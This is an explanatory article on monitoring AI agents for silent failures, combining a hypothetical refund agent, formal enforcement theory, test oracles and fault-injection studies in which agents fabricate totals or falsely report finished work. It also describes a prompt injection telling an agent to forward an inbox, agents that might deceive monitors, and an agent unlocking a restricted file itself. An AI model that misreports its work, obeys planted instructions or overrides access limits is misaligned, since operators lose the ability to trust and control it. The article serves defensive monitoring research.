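# Monitoring AI agents for silent failures within granted permissions

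## What silent failures are and why permissions do not catch them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, by calling tools and reading what they return. Businesses use agents to answer support tickets, edit code, search databases and book travel. An agent can stay within every limit its operator set and still do the job wrongly. If no sign of the error reaches anyone who could act on it, the failure is silent. Operators need something other than tighter limits to find such failures.

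### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it has no memory between calls and cannot run anything, according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The model can write a request, such as "look up the orders of customer 2207", but ordinary code, called the harness, has to carry it out. The harness calls the model, passes the request to outside software (a database, a file system, a command shell, or an API, which lets one program request data or actions from another) and returns the result to the model. A tool call is one request and its result. Some companies call everything around the model a harness, but the narrower sense is the useful one for monitoring because every request and result passes through that code.

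A permission is a rule about which actions, data or tools an agent may use. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to the language its customers use to write such rules, gives a typical example. The rule lets a user named John issue refunds through a refund tool if the amount is below $500; another version names the user "refund-agent". The rule checks the caller, the tool, the gateway and the amount. If no rule permits a request, the system refuses it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the check happens outside the agent's own code, before the tool runs, so a confused or manipulated agent cannot bypass it.

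A sandbox is an isolated environment that blocks actions outside the agent's permissions. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which decide whether a tool call runs, from isolation, which restricts what a command can reach once it runs. Anthropic's sandbox restricts access to both files and the network because an agent that escapes through one can usually reach the other.

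### Four failures under a $500 limit

A hypothetical support agent for an online shop is allowed to look up orders, message customers and refund up to $500 at a time. It can go wrong in at least four ways without exceeding that limit.

- **The wrong order.** A customer reports that her blender arrived broken. She has two recent orders, the blender for $84 and a kettle for $61. The agent sends the kettle's order number to the refund tool, which pays out $61.
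- **The short list.** A parcel with five items, worth $210 together, never arrived. The order database returns three of the items, worth $126, and nothing in the reply marks the gap. The agent refunds $126 and calls it the full amount.
- **The misread policy.** The shop does not refund clearance goods, and for months the agent applied that rule correctly. Then the model gets worse under the same name, perhaps because its provider changed a setting. The agent now overlooks the exclusion and pays $140 for a clearance jacket.
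- **The missing refund.** The agent never calls the refund tool. It writes to the blender's owner that her $84 is on its way.

These examples are plausible. In an experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The short list in the shop example is the same mistake. The cause is a silent fault, a defect that makes a tool return a wrong or incomplete result that looks successful. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found at least one such fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

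The missing refund is a false success, meaning the agent claims it finished the task but the environment's record shows it didn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, on one suite of simulated everyday apps, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between an agent's claim and the outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

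### Defining silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result that an agent produces through permitted actions, with no error signal reaching anyone who could act on it. Some researchers define the term slightly differently, which matters when comparing their numbers.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluates each action separately, against a correct effect defined before the action runs. An action succeeds if it produces that effect. It fails cleanly if the system refuses it or it does nothing. In either case, the agent learns of the problem and can try again. An action fails silently if it has the wrong effect and no signal follows. In the paper's example, an agent replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the file has shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent reports success. An unsupported option in a shell command typically fails cleanly, because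 it produces an error message that the agent can read.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, Wu (2026) defines a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. This includes errors that some component recorded. For example, one part of the system dropped into an unfiltered mode for five days and wrote a log line about it, which nobody read. That log line might count as a signal under Althoubi's definition, but it made no difference to the operator, which is a good reason to prefer Wu's wider definition for monitoring.

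In a third, narrower usage, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the term to security flaws that the usual checks on agents' code miss, and counts 170 of them in 1,030 recorded runs. The runs came from two security-focused datasets, so the proportion cannot be used to estimate how often a support agent gets a refund wrong.

### What a sandbox acts on

Whether an action is permitted and whether its result is right are separate questions. Crossing them gives four cells.

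| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | The agent refunds $84 for the broken blender. The call runs, and nothing needs to intervene. | The wrong order, the short list, the misread policy, the missing refund. Permissions and sandbox let all of them through. **Needs a monitor.** |
| **Forbidden** | The shop owes a customer exactly $500, but the rule only allows amounts below $500. **The rule blocks the refund.** | The agent tries to refund $900 on a $90 order. **The rule blocks the refund.** |

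A sandbox or permission rule acts on the bottom row and treats both cells there alike. The lower-left cell comes from AWS's own example, in which the written requirement is "$500 or less" but the code tests for less than 500, so the rule would refuse a proper refund of $500. The refusal would annoy the customer, but it would leave a trace that someone can follow up.

The upper-right cell needs a monitor, meaning any program, model or person that examines an agent's work for failures, during the run or after it. The limit still caps what one bad refund can cost, but it cannot distinguish an $84 refund on the right order from a $61 refund on the wrong one. The same holds for coding agents. Anthropic warns that if a sandbox gives an agent write access to a project directory, the agent can still modify the code in it. An agent needs that access to edit code, but the access also lets it edit the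 code badly.

Better rules can move some errors from the upper-right cell to the forbidden row, but only errors that somebody foresaw and could express as a test on a tool call. AWS offers rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session, such as one that requires approval before a transfer or keeps a running total under a budget. The shop could require the agent to look up an order before refunding it, and to refund no more than the order's price. The kettle refund would pass both tests, because the agent looked up the kettle and refunded its $61 price. The short list would also pass if the rule used the same faulty database. A rule could stop the clearance refund if someone had written the exclusion into it and the tool call included the product's status. The missing refund involves no refund call for a rule to check.

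### Silent to whom

A failure is silent only relative to some observer. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where a component was still running but not working properly. In one, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost most of its network connection, for example because of a driver bug. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, small regular messages that mean "still running", but these travelled by a local route that did not use the broken network. The detector therefore kept recording the machine as healthy, and recovery did not begin until a user complained.

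Huang and colleagues call the condition underlying gray failure differential observability. Their model has a system, an "app" (a program or a person) that uses it, an observer inside the system that gathers information about its health, and a reactor that starts repairs when the observer detects a problem. If the app and the observer both find the system healthy, there is no failure. If both detect a problem, repairs will soon follow. If only the observer detects it, repairs can start before users suffer. In a gray failure, at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, so the reactor doesn't start repairs even though users are suffering.

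The support agent fits this model up to a point. The customer is the app, the shop's dashboard is the observer and the engineer on call is the reactor. The blender's owner may notice that she received $61 instead of $84, and if she writes in again, the case becomes an ordinary gray failure. But the customer with the clearance jacket got money that the shop did not owe him. He has little reason to complain and may not know that anything went wrong. The system then looks healthy both to him and on the dashboard, so the case counts as "no failure" under the 2017 scheme. Because the scheme defines failure by these two views, it cannot include an error that appears in neither. Counting such errors requires ground truth, an independent record of the right answer or of the true final state.

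In the case of the missing refund, the customer sees a friendly message that her money is coming, and she probably won't learn otherwise until she checks her bank statement. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and regards it as an escalation of gray failure, because the observer receives a false sign of health instead of no sign.

### Why the usual signals stay normal

Operators of web services watch a small set of measurements. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, recommends four above all: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is). Most teams also track uptime, the share of time the service responds. The quickest way to detect errors is to check the HTTP status code a web server attaches to each reply. A 200 means success, and a code in the 500s means the server failed.

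When the agent refunds the kettle, the refund service receives a valid order number and a valid amount, pays out, and returns 200. The service processes the request correctly, but the request doesn't match the customer's complaint, which the service never receives.

The short list also arrives with a 200 status at normal speed, and nothing in its form shows that it is defective. Dip and colleagues describe a similar case in which a catalogue API receives a question with two conditions, ignores one because its documentation misnames the filter, and returns a well-formed count that is too high. When the agent misreads the policy, the model's provider still returns fluent text with a 200, and a model that is worse at reading policies can answer just as fast. The missing refund produces no error because the agent sent nothing that could fail, and the conversation may even finish a little sooner.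 A graph of traffic to the refund service would show if the agent stopped issuing refunds altogether, but one missing request is too small a change to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

Google's engineers count a 200 reply with the wrong content as an "implicit" error, and their chapter says that only end-to-end tests can detect it. For an agent, an end-to-end test means comparing the finished job with ground truth, which can only catch errors in the details it compares. In an illustrative refund test from Anthropic, the coded checks require a resolved ticket, a refund with the status "processed", and a call to the refund tool for at most $100. These checks would catch the missing refund, but the kettle refund would pass all three because none of them checks which order the money was for.

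### Honest error, attack and deception

An agent can produce a wrong result by mistake, or because an outsider has steered it by planting instructions in content its tools return, such as a web page or a product review. This attack is called prompt injection. Sandboxes address part of the threat. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* justifies network isolation as a way to stop a hijacked agent from leaking sensitive information or downloading malware. But a hijacked support agent could still refund the wrong order for $61, and the permission rule would allow it.

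A model might also deceive on purpose, by writing a false report or shaping its work to get past a check. Althoubi leaves that possibility out of his tests. He assumes "a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one", and says that an agent that games the check calls for a sandbox. Wu reaches a similar view from incidents in actual use. He documents four cases of fabrication, all caused by the surrounding system feeding the model error messages and stale alerts. In each case, the model continued fluently from that text, as its training had prepared it to do.

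A message about an $84 refund that does not exist reads the same whether the model lost track of its steps or set out to mislead, so the record alone often cannot show which happened. The motive makes little difference if a monitor compares the message with the payment ledger and the agent cannot alter the ledger. It matters a great deal if the monitor relies on the agent's own account, since a deceptive agent could write that account to mislead the monitor. The available evidence on silent failures mostly concerns honest error, and a monitor that does well against honest error may do much worse against an agent that is trying to evade it.

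## Theory: what a sandbox can enforce and what checking correctness requires

Permission rules for agents descend from a design about fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) warned that the systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a user who set out to break in. The Air Force's studies from those years produced the reference monitor, software that controls access by subjects (people and programs) to objects such as files. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

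The gateway that checks an agent's tool calls follows the same design and shares its limits.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the exact limits of such monitors. It considers any mechanism that watches the steps of a running system and halts the system when it is about to break a policy. The mechanism has information only about the steps so far, not about what the system will do next or what it would have done under other circumstances.

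A policy separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, and p(σ) means that run σ is acceptable. Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce only policies that meet three conditions.

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A system satisfies it exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ that the system can produce.
2. Nothing redeems a bad beginning. If p(τ) is false for some finite beginning τ, then p is false for every run that starts with τ.
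3. Every bad run goes bad at a definite step. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is a forbidden operation, and the monitor can stop the run just before it.

In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a rule prohibits the seller from doing anything except providing the service once a customer has paid. The seller can comply by doing nothing. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the seller might still deliver. For the same reason, a rule for the support agent that every customer who deserves a refund eventually gets one is not a safety property either.

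Adding a deadline such as "within three days" makes the refund rule a safety property, because the bad thing now happens at a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce the rule by halting the agent, since the deadline will pass anyway. Schneider uses such a deadline to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. However, a monitor can detect that the three days have passed and alert an engineer, which is already a large improvement for silent failures.

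The result also depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. Monitors that can insert and suppress actions, instead of only halting the run, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. A harness could in principle issue a refund that the agent failed to issue, but it would first have to establish that the shop owed one.

### Much of correctness is a safety property too

Correctness requirements can be safety properties, so Schneider's theorem doesn't show that correctness is beyond what a sandbox can enforce. For example, "never tell a customer about a refund that nobody issued" is a safety property. The agent violates it at a definite step, when it sends the message, and no later step can make the message true at the time it was sent.

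A monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no refund" and moves to "refunded" when the refund tool confirms a payment on the customer's order. In the first state, it blocks any message that announces a refund. Schneider describes a nearly identical machine for a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The same kind of monitor can handle some omissions if the rule restricts an event that the harness controls, for example "never close a ticket while the shop still owes a refund on it".

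The rule is hard to evaluate. Schneider points out that his file-reading rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, the refund rule needs a definition of "announces a refund" that covers messages such as "your $84 is on its way", "all sorted!" and "check your card on Friday". Ordinary code can match phrases that somebody listed in advance. A second language model could read the message for its meaning, but it will sometimes be wrong, so enforcement would lose the certainty that made it attractive.

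In the short-list case, a monitor that watches only the agent's steps lacks the information it needs. The rule would be "never refund less than the lost items cost", but those steps contain only three of the five items. In the kettle case, the conversation contains everything relevant, but somebody has to interpret the complaint to know which order it concerns. In the clearance jacket case, the monitor needs both the shop's policy and the product's status.

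A few requirements do fall outside Schneider's class. For example, the shop may want a customer's name to have no influence on the refund. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have paid the same customer under another name, and no single run contains that information. The requirement therefore fails the first condition, as do rules about information flow, which restrict what an observer can infer from a system's behavior.

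So for three of the four failures in the shop, and for most of the fourth, the obstacle is the specification or what the monitor can observe, and a better monitor of the same kind would not remove it.

### What permission systems for agents guarantee

Within their scope, permission systems give guarantees that checking afterwards cannot match. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more developed examples. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

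A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker might plant text that causes the model to propose looser rules, so Progent passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows no new calls. Any other change needs approval. Without approval, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

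In Progent's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which turn out to be summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on Slack. The first policy allows only the search for Alice's email. Adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent restricts posts to that name without approval. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the instruction leads the model that writes the rules to propose permission to send email, that addition would require approval, and the approver can refuse it.

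On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks on agents that handle banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone cut it to 2.5%. For the main tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every addition, to imitate a careless user, so the drop in those runs came from the rules that the language model wrote and not from confinement.

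Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't stop attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs, such as a trick that makes an agent prefer one seller's product among several valid options. They also say it doesn't cover text that the agent writes. The missing refund is text of that kind. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

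### Tighter rules encode part of the answer

A rule that caps each refund at the order's price encodes one fact about correct refunds, which is that they never exceed that price. It would stop the agent from refunding $499 on the $84 blender, which the $500 limit allows, and from issuing any other refund above the order's price.

After the agent looks up the customer's orders, the rule writer in a system like Progent could limit the refund tool to the blender's order number and to $84, which would stop the kettle refund. But the rule writer has to work out from the complaint which order the customer meant. In the AgentDojo tests, GPT-4o was both the agent and the rule writer. A model that confuses two orders when it issues a refund may well confuse them when it writes the rule, which would then block the right refund and permit the wrong one.

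Tighter rules also block good work. If the shop owes the blender's owner $84 plus $9 for return postage, the price rule blocks a correct refund of $93. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the looser one it replaces, but may also forbid acceptable runs, and that the strictest policy forbids everything. An agent that never acts breaks no safety rule, which is a reason to measure completed work as well as violations.

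### The oracle problem

A rule that permitted all correct refunds and no others would have to contain the right answer to every ticket. Software testers have long struggled with the same requirement. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) credits Elaine Weyuker with observing that testers usually cannot, in practice, get an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Their example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. A tester can confirm that the route exists by checking each link, but confirming that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem. Checking an agent's work is often similar. A monitor can easily confirm that a refund went to a real order, but it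 has to redo much of the agent's reasoning to confirm that the order was the right one.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the standard precisely by comparing any real oracle with an imaginary one that is always right. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound monitor misses failures, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

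Their survey sorts oracles by where the knowledge of correct behavior comes from. It may come from a formal specification, from something the tester can derive it from, such as an earlier version of the program, or from a person. Implicit oracles catch faults that are wrong in any program, such as crashes. The error counts on an operator's dashboard are mostly implicit oracles, and silent failures are by definition the ones they miss. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications, 317 of them on formal specifications, but they remark that practitioners seldom write specifications. A support desk is unlikely to have one, so it must rely on partial oracles.

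### Contracts

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) proposes that programmers state what each routine requires and what it delivers. He compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The client provides a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. A routine's caller must likewise meet a precondition, and the routine must meet a postcondition. A broken precondition means the bug is in the caller, while a broken postcondition means it is in the routine.

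For the refund tool, a precondition could require that the order exists and that the refund is no more than the order's price. A postcondition could require that the total refunded on the order has risen by exactly the amount of the refund. For the order database, a postcondition could require that the number of items returned equals the item count on the parcel's label. This check would expose the short list and trace the fault to the database rather than the agent.

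The harness should check preconditions on every call, because a language model may meet a precondition on a thousand calls and violate it on the next. This departs from Meyer's advice to programmers, which is to check each condition in only one place because redundant checks add complexity. He lets a routine assume that its callers meet the precondition, which is reasonable when the callers are correct code that will keep meeting it.

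The kettle refund satisfies both of the refund tool's conditions, since neither mentions the complaint.

### Metamorphic relations

Chen and colleagues found a way to test a program without knowing the right answer to any particular question, by checking relations that must hold between its answers. For example, in a network where every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x. If a program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong.

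Another of their examples shows why testing further after a correct answer is worthwhile. A faulty search program looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6. The tester then searches for the two neighbors, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither is in the list. The program skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half, and the search for 25 happened not to need the skipped entry.

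The monitor could check the short list in the same way. It could query the order database for the parcel's items costing $50 or less, then for those costing more, and compare the two replies with the full list. If the database cuts every reply off after three rows, the two partial lists may add up to five items while the full list has three. But if two rows are missing from the database altogether, all three replies agree and the check misses the error, because metamorphic relations can only expose inconsistencies.

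They also help with the requirement about customers' names, which no monitor could judge from a single run. The shop can run the same complaint under two names and compare the refunds. Language models complicate the comparison because, as Shi and colleagues note, even a small change of wording can change an agent's decision. One mismatch shows that at least one run was wrong, but the shop would have to repeat the pair many times to show that the name was the cause.

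Chen and colleagues add the practical restriction that tests on a live system must not modify its database. A monitor can repeat a search any number of times, but it shouldn't issue a second refund to check whether the amounts match.

### An independent record

The state of a database after the work is done can also serve as evidence, and Barr and colleagues include it in what a tester may observe. For the missing refund, the payment ledger is a nearly perfect oracle because it contains no payment that matches the agent's message.

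The record used to check for an error has to be independent of whatever caused it. For example, comparing the order database with the warehouse's packing list can reveal missing rows that the database alone can't. A record may also show what happened without showing what should have happened. The ledger accurately shows $61 for the kettle, and the customer's complaint is the only evidence that this amount is wrong, so somebody has to read the complaint to catch the error.

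### Buying time for detection

A monitor that enforces a rule has to decide before the action happens, using only the information it has then. If the shop can delay or undo the action, a slower check becomes useful. For example, if the shop holds each refund for a day, an overnight job could compare refunds with packing lists, and a person could read the doubtful cases. But every customer then waits a day, including the large majority whose refunds are correct. The agent can't undo some actions, such as sending a message that the customer has already read.

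In a dry run, the refund tool reports what it would do, such as "pay $61 for the kettle", without doing it, and the agent shows this to the customer. She is the one person who certainly knows which item arrived broken, so she can supply the missing specification. The method also depends on the customer wanting the right answer, and the one with the clearance jacket would happily confirm his $140 refund.

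### How many alarms are real

Partial oracles raise false alarms, and when failures are rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real ones. If 2% of 10,000 tasks fail silently, there are 200 failures and 9,800 correct tasks. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 160 of the failures and 490 of the correct tasks. Only 160 of its 650 alarms are real, so its precision is about 25%.

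| | 5% false-positive rate | 0.5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Correct tasks flagged | 490 | 49 |
| Failures missed | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 25% | 77% |

With failure rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is small, precision depends much more on f than on r. If b is about 2% and f is 5%, raising recall from 80% to 100% lifts precision only from 25% to 29%. Keeping recall at 80% and cutting f to 0.5% lifts it to 77%. This favors exact checks, which are tests that every correct result must pass. A check that caught only 60 of the 200 failures but never flagged a correct task would have a precision of 100%.

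Whether 25% is good enough depends on what an alarm does. If it sends the task to a reviewer, she finds a real failure in about one of every four tasks she checks, compared with one in fifty if she picked tasks at random. At five minutes per task, she would need about 54 hours to check the 650 alarms, or about 17 hours to check the 209 alarms at the lower rate. If an alarm blocks the refund, the shop delays 490 correct refunds to stop 160 wrong ones, and would probably switch the monitor off.

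A monitor's precision also changes with the agent's failure rate. If a better model cuts silent failures from 2% to 0.2%, the monitor with the 0.5% false-positive rate flags 16 real failures and about 50 correct tasks in 10,000 tasks, and its precision falls from 77% to 24%. In experiments where researchers make half of the runs fail, even the worse monitor, with its 5% false-positive rate, would reach a precision of 94%. An operator can estimate a published monitor's precision on live traffic from its recall, its false-positive rate and the operator's own failure rate.

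## Fault-injection experiments: what agents do with wrong or incomplete tool results

On live traffic, nobody knows which tasks failed silently, so nobody can measure how many failures a monitor misses. Fault-injection experiments avoid this problem by breaking a tool in a known way, keeping the correct data, and grading the agent's answer against it. For example, an engineer could test the shop's support agent by deleting two of the five lost items from the order database's reply. The correct refund is still $210. If the agent finds the missing items some other way and refunds $210, it has recovered. If it reports that it can't confirm the list, it has failed honestly. If it refunds $126 and calls that the full amount, it has failed silently.

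### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Tools Fail*. They gave each of five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's answers. They had made every answer wrong by replacing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign, so that 25 became 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with their best results without a calculator.

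A short warning that the tool can make mistakes helped the weaker models most. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, they rejected it more often if many of its characters were wrong, while the numerical size of the error mattered less. They also caught more errors on problems they could solve themselves.

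That last finding limits how far the experiment applies to business agents. A model can check a multiplication by redoing it, but it can't know from its training how many items a customer's parcel contained. Sun and colleagues also tested a less artificial case, a simulated household robot whose object detector might mistake a tomato for an apple. Two models that could see the image judged whether to accept the output of the robot's tools. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale up to 100, reached only 60 to 70.

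### Truncated data and denied access

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on longer jobs, with real files, databases and a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks, each needing a minimum of two to seven tool calls, and gave every task an alternative route to the answer in case a tool failed. They injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared half the time when the agent tried again. The other faults, such as a missing file or a truncated result, persisted.

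Four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with injected faults. A separate model compared each final answer with the ground truth and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. In this study, a fabrication is any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, including a sum calculated correctly from incomplete rows. The grades were fairly reliable, since two judge models agreed on 94% of them. The same two models agreed on only 67% of a sample when they had to classify the agent's behavior, for example as a retry loop or a drift away from the goal.

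Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended correctly and 6% to 26% ended in fabrication. An agent's success rate did not reliably predict how it failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% against 5.5%). An operator comparing only their success rates would miss the gap in fabrication, which matters most for silent failure.

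The type of fault mattered too. The table gives five of the nine, pooled across the four agents.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |

Denied access produced the fewest correct answers, but in most of those runs the agent said it had failed. Truncated data produced far more correct answers but also the most fabrications. The 38.3% is probably too low for data that really is incomplete, because truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for example when the targeted call had returned only one row.

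Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variation came from something else, perhaps the tasks, so the results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does.

### Why agents accept a partial result

The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had only half the table. The tool call had succeeded and the rows looked normal, so the agent didn't get the kind of error that usually prompts a retry.

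Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. Agents received truncated or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of those runs, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of the 554 ended in fabrication. It is unclear whether more retries would have helped, because only 55 runs included more than one and the faults returned damaged data on every attempt.

The study also reports that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, against 20.7% when they retried at most once. This difference is weak evidence that retrying reduces fabrication, because the low-retry group includes every run with a truncated result. A truncated result never visibly fails, so those runs count as having no retries, and they had the most fabrication. When the tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent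 retried.

A second experiment, by Kaynar and colleagues, gives better evidence because it broke the same call in the same task and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none when the data was reported unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the two rates were similar (37% and 33%).

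Reasoning gives an agent some chance to notice that data is missing. When the agents had to act without writing out their reasoning first, fabrication on truncated data rose from 38% to 52%. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value cut fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but it did not help with truncated data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agent that reported $32,000 had no reason to think any data was unavailable.

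In most runs, the agents could not change a file's access settings. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could unlock the file itself. Few operators would want a support agent to do that, and it would probably be better for them if the agent honestly reported that the file was locked.

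### A second model that checks the work

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appears in a run, the monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent advice up to five times. It might tell the agent to stop repeating a call that will never work, or to look for the data elsewhere. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks, three of them in ordinary code.

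1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in everything the tools returned. If none of them appears, the monitor rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and then checks the new version.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recomputes it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. This has to happen before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
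4. A language model reads the remaining answers for drift, meaning that the agent has answered a materially different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the numbers.

A rejection asks the agent to revise, and the agent can resubmit once, so a mistaken rejection does not necessarily lose a correct answer.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The two Llama agents gained the most. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some of the overall gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from detecting errors. On average, the monitor added 6.4 model calls to a run of 11 agent steps.

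The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because its step-by-step review begins only after an error. The final checks also miss truncation. For the $32,000 answer, recomputing the sum from the retrieved rows gives $32,000 again. An independent record, such as a separate count of the table's expected rows, would reveal that rows were missing.

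An earlier version of the monitor asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong, a precision of only 39% even in an experiment full of injected faults. Another 39 were correct. The model saw the same tool results as the agent and had no way to verify the answer. A total computed from incomplete rows could therefore look well supported, while a correct total that no tool had printed could look invented. The later version asks the model a narrower question and leaves the arithmetic to code.

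### Errors that common sense could catch

Truncated rows can be impossible to detect from the reply alone. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tests errors that an attentive reader should notice. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Faults are either explicit, returning an error message, or implicit, returning a well-formed reply with wrong content. They are also either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent, affecting every call to that tool.

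A language model wrote the wrong replies, following instructions to make them detectable with only common sense or basic logic. They include a negative price, a list of two items with a stated count of ten, and a record updated before it was created. Some replies are off-topic, such as Tokyo's weather for a question about Beijing, or flight details in place of a hotel booking.

Even so, implicit faults reduced task completion far more than explicit ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all tools worked. It completed 49% with a transient explicit fault and 27% with a permanent one, but only about 6% with either kind of implicit fault. When given a warning that tools can fail and an instruction to consider whether returned data made sense, the model completed 28% of tasks with transient implicit faults and 25% with permanent ones.

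With the warning in place, the nine models' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap was 54 points for transient faults and 21 for permanent ones. The smaller gap doesn't show that agents handled permanent implicit faults well, because they recovered from only 38% of permanent explicit faults, which left less room for a drop.

These scores measure recovery rather than honesty. If another tool could have done the job, an agent that notices the wrong reply and stops still fails the task. So Claude's 6% does not mean the other 94% of runs failed silently. The averages also combine all kinds of wrong replies, so they don't show how agents handle off-topic ones.

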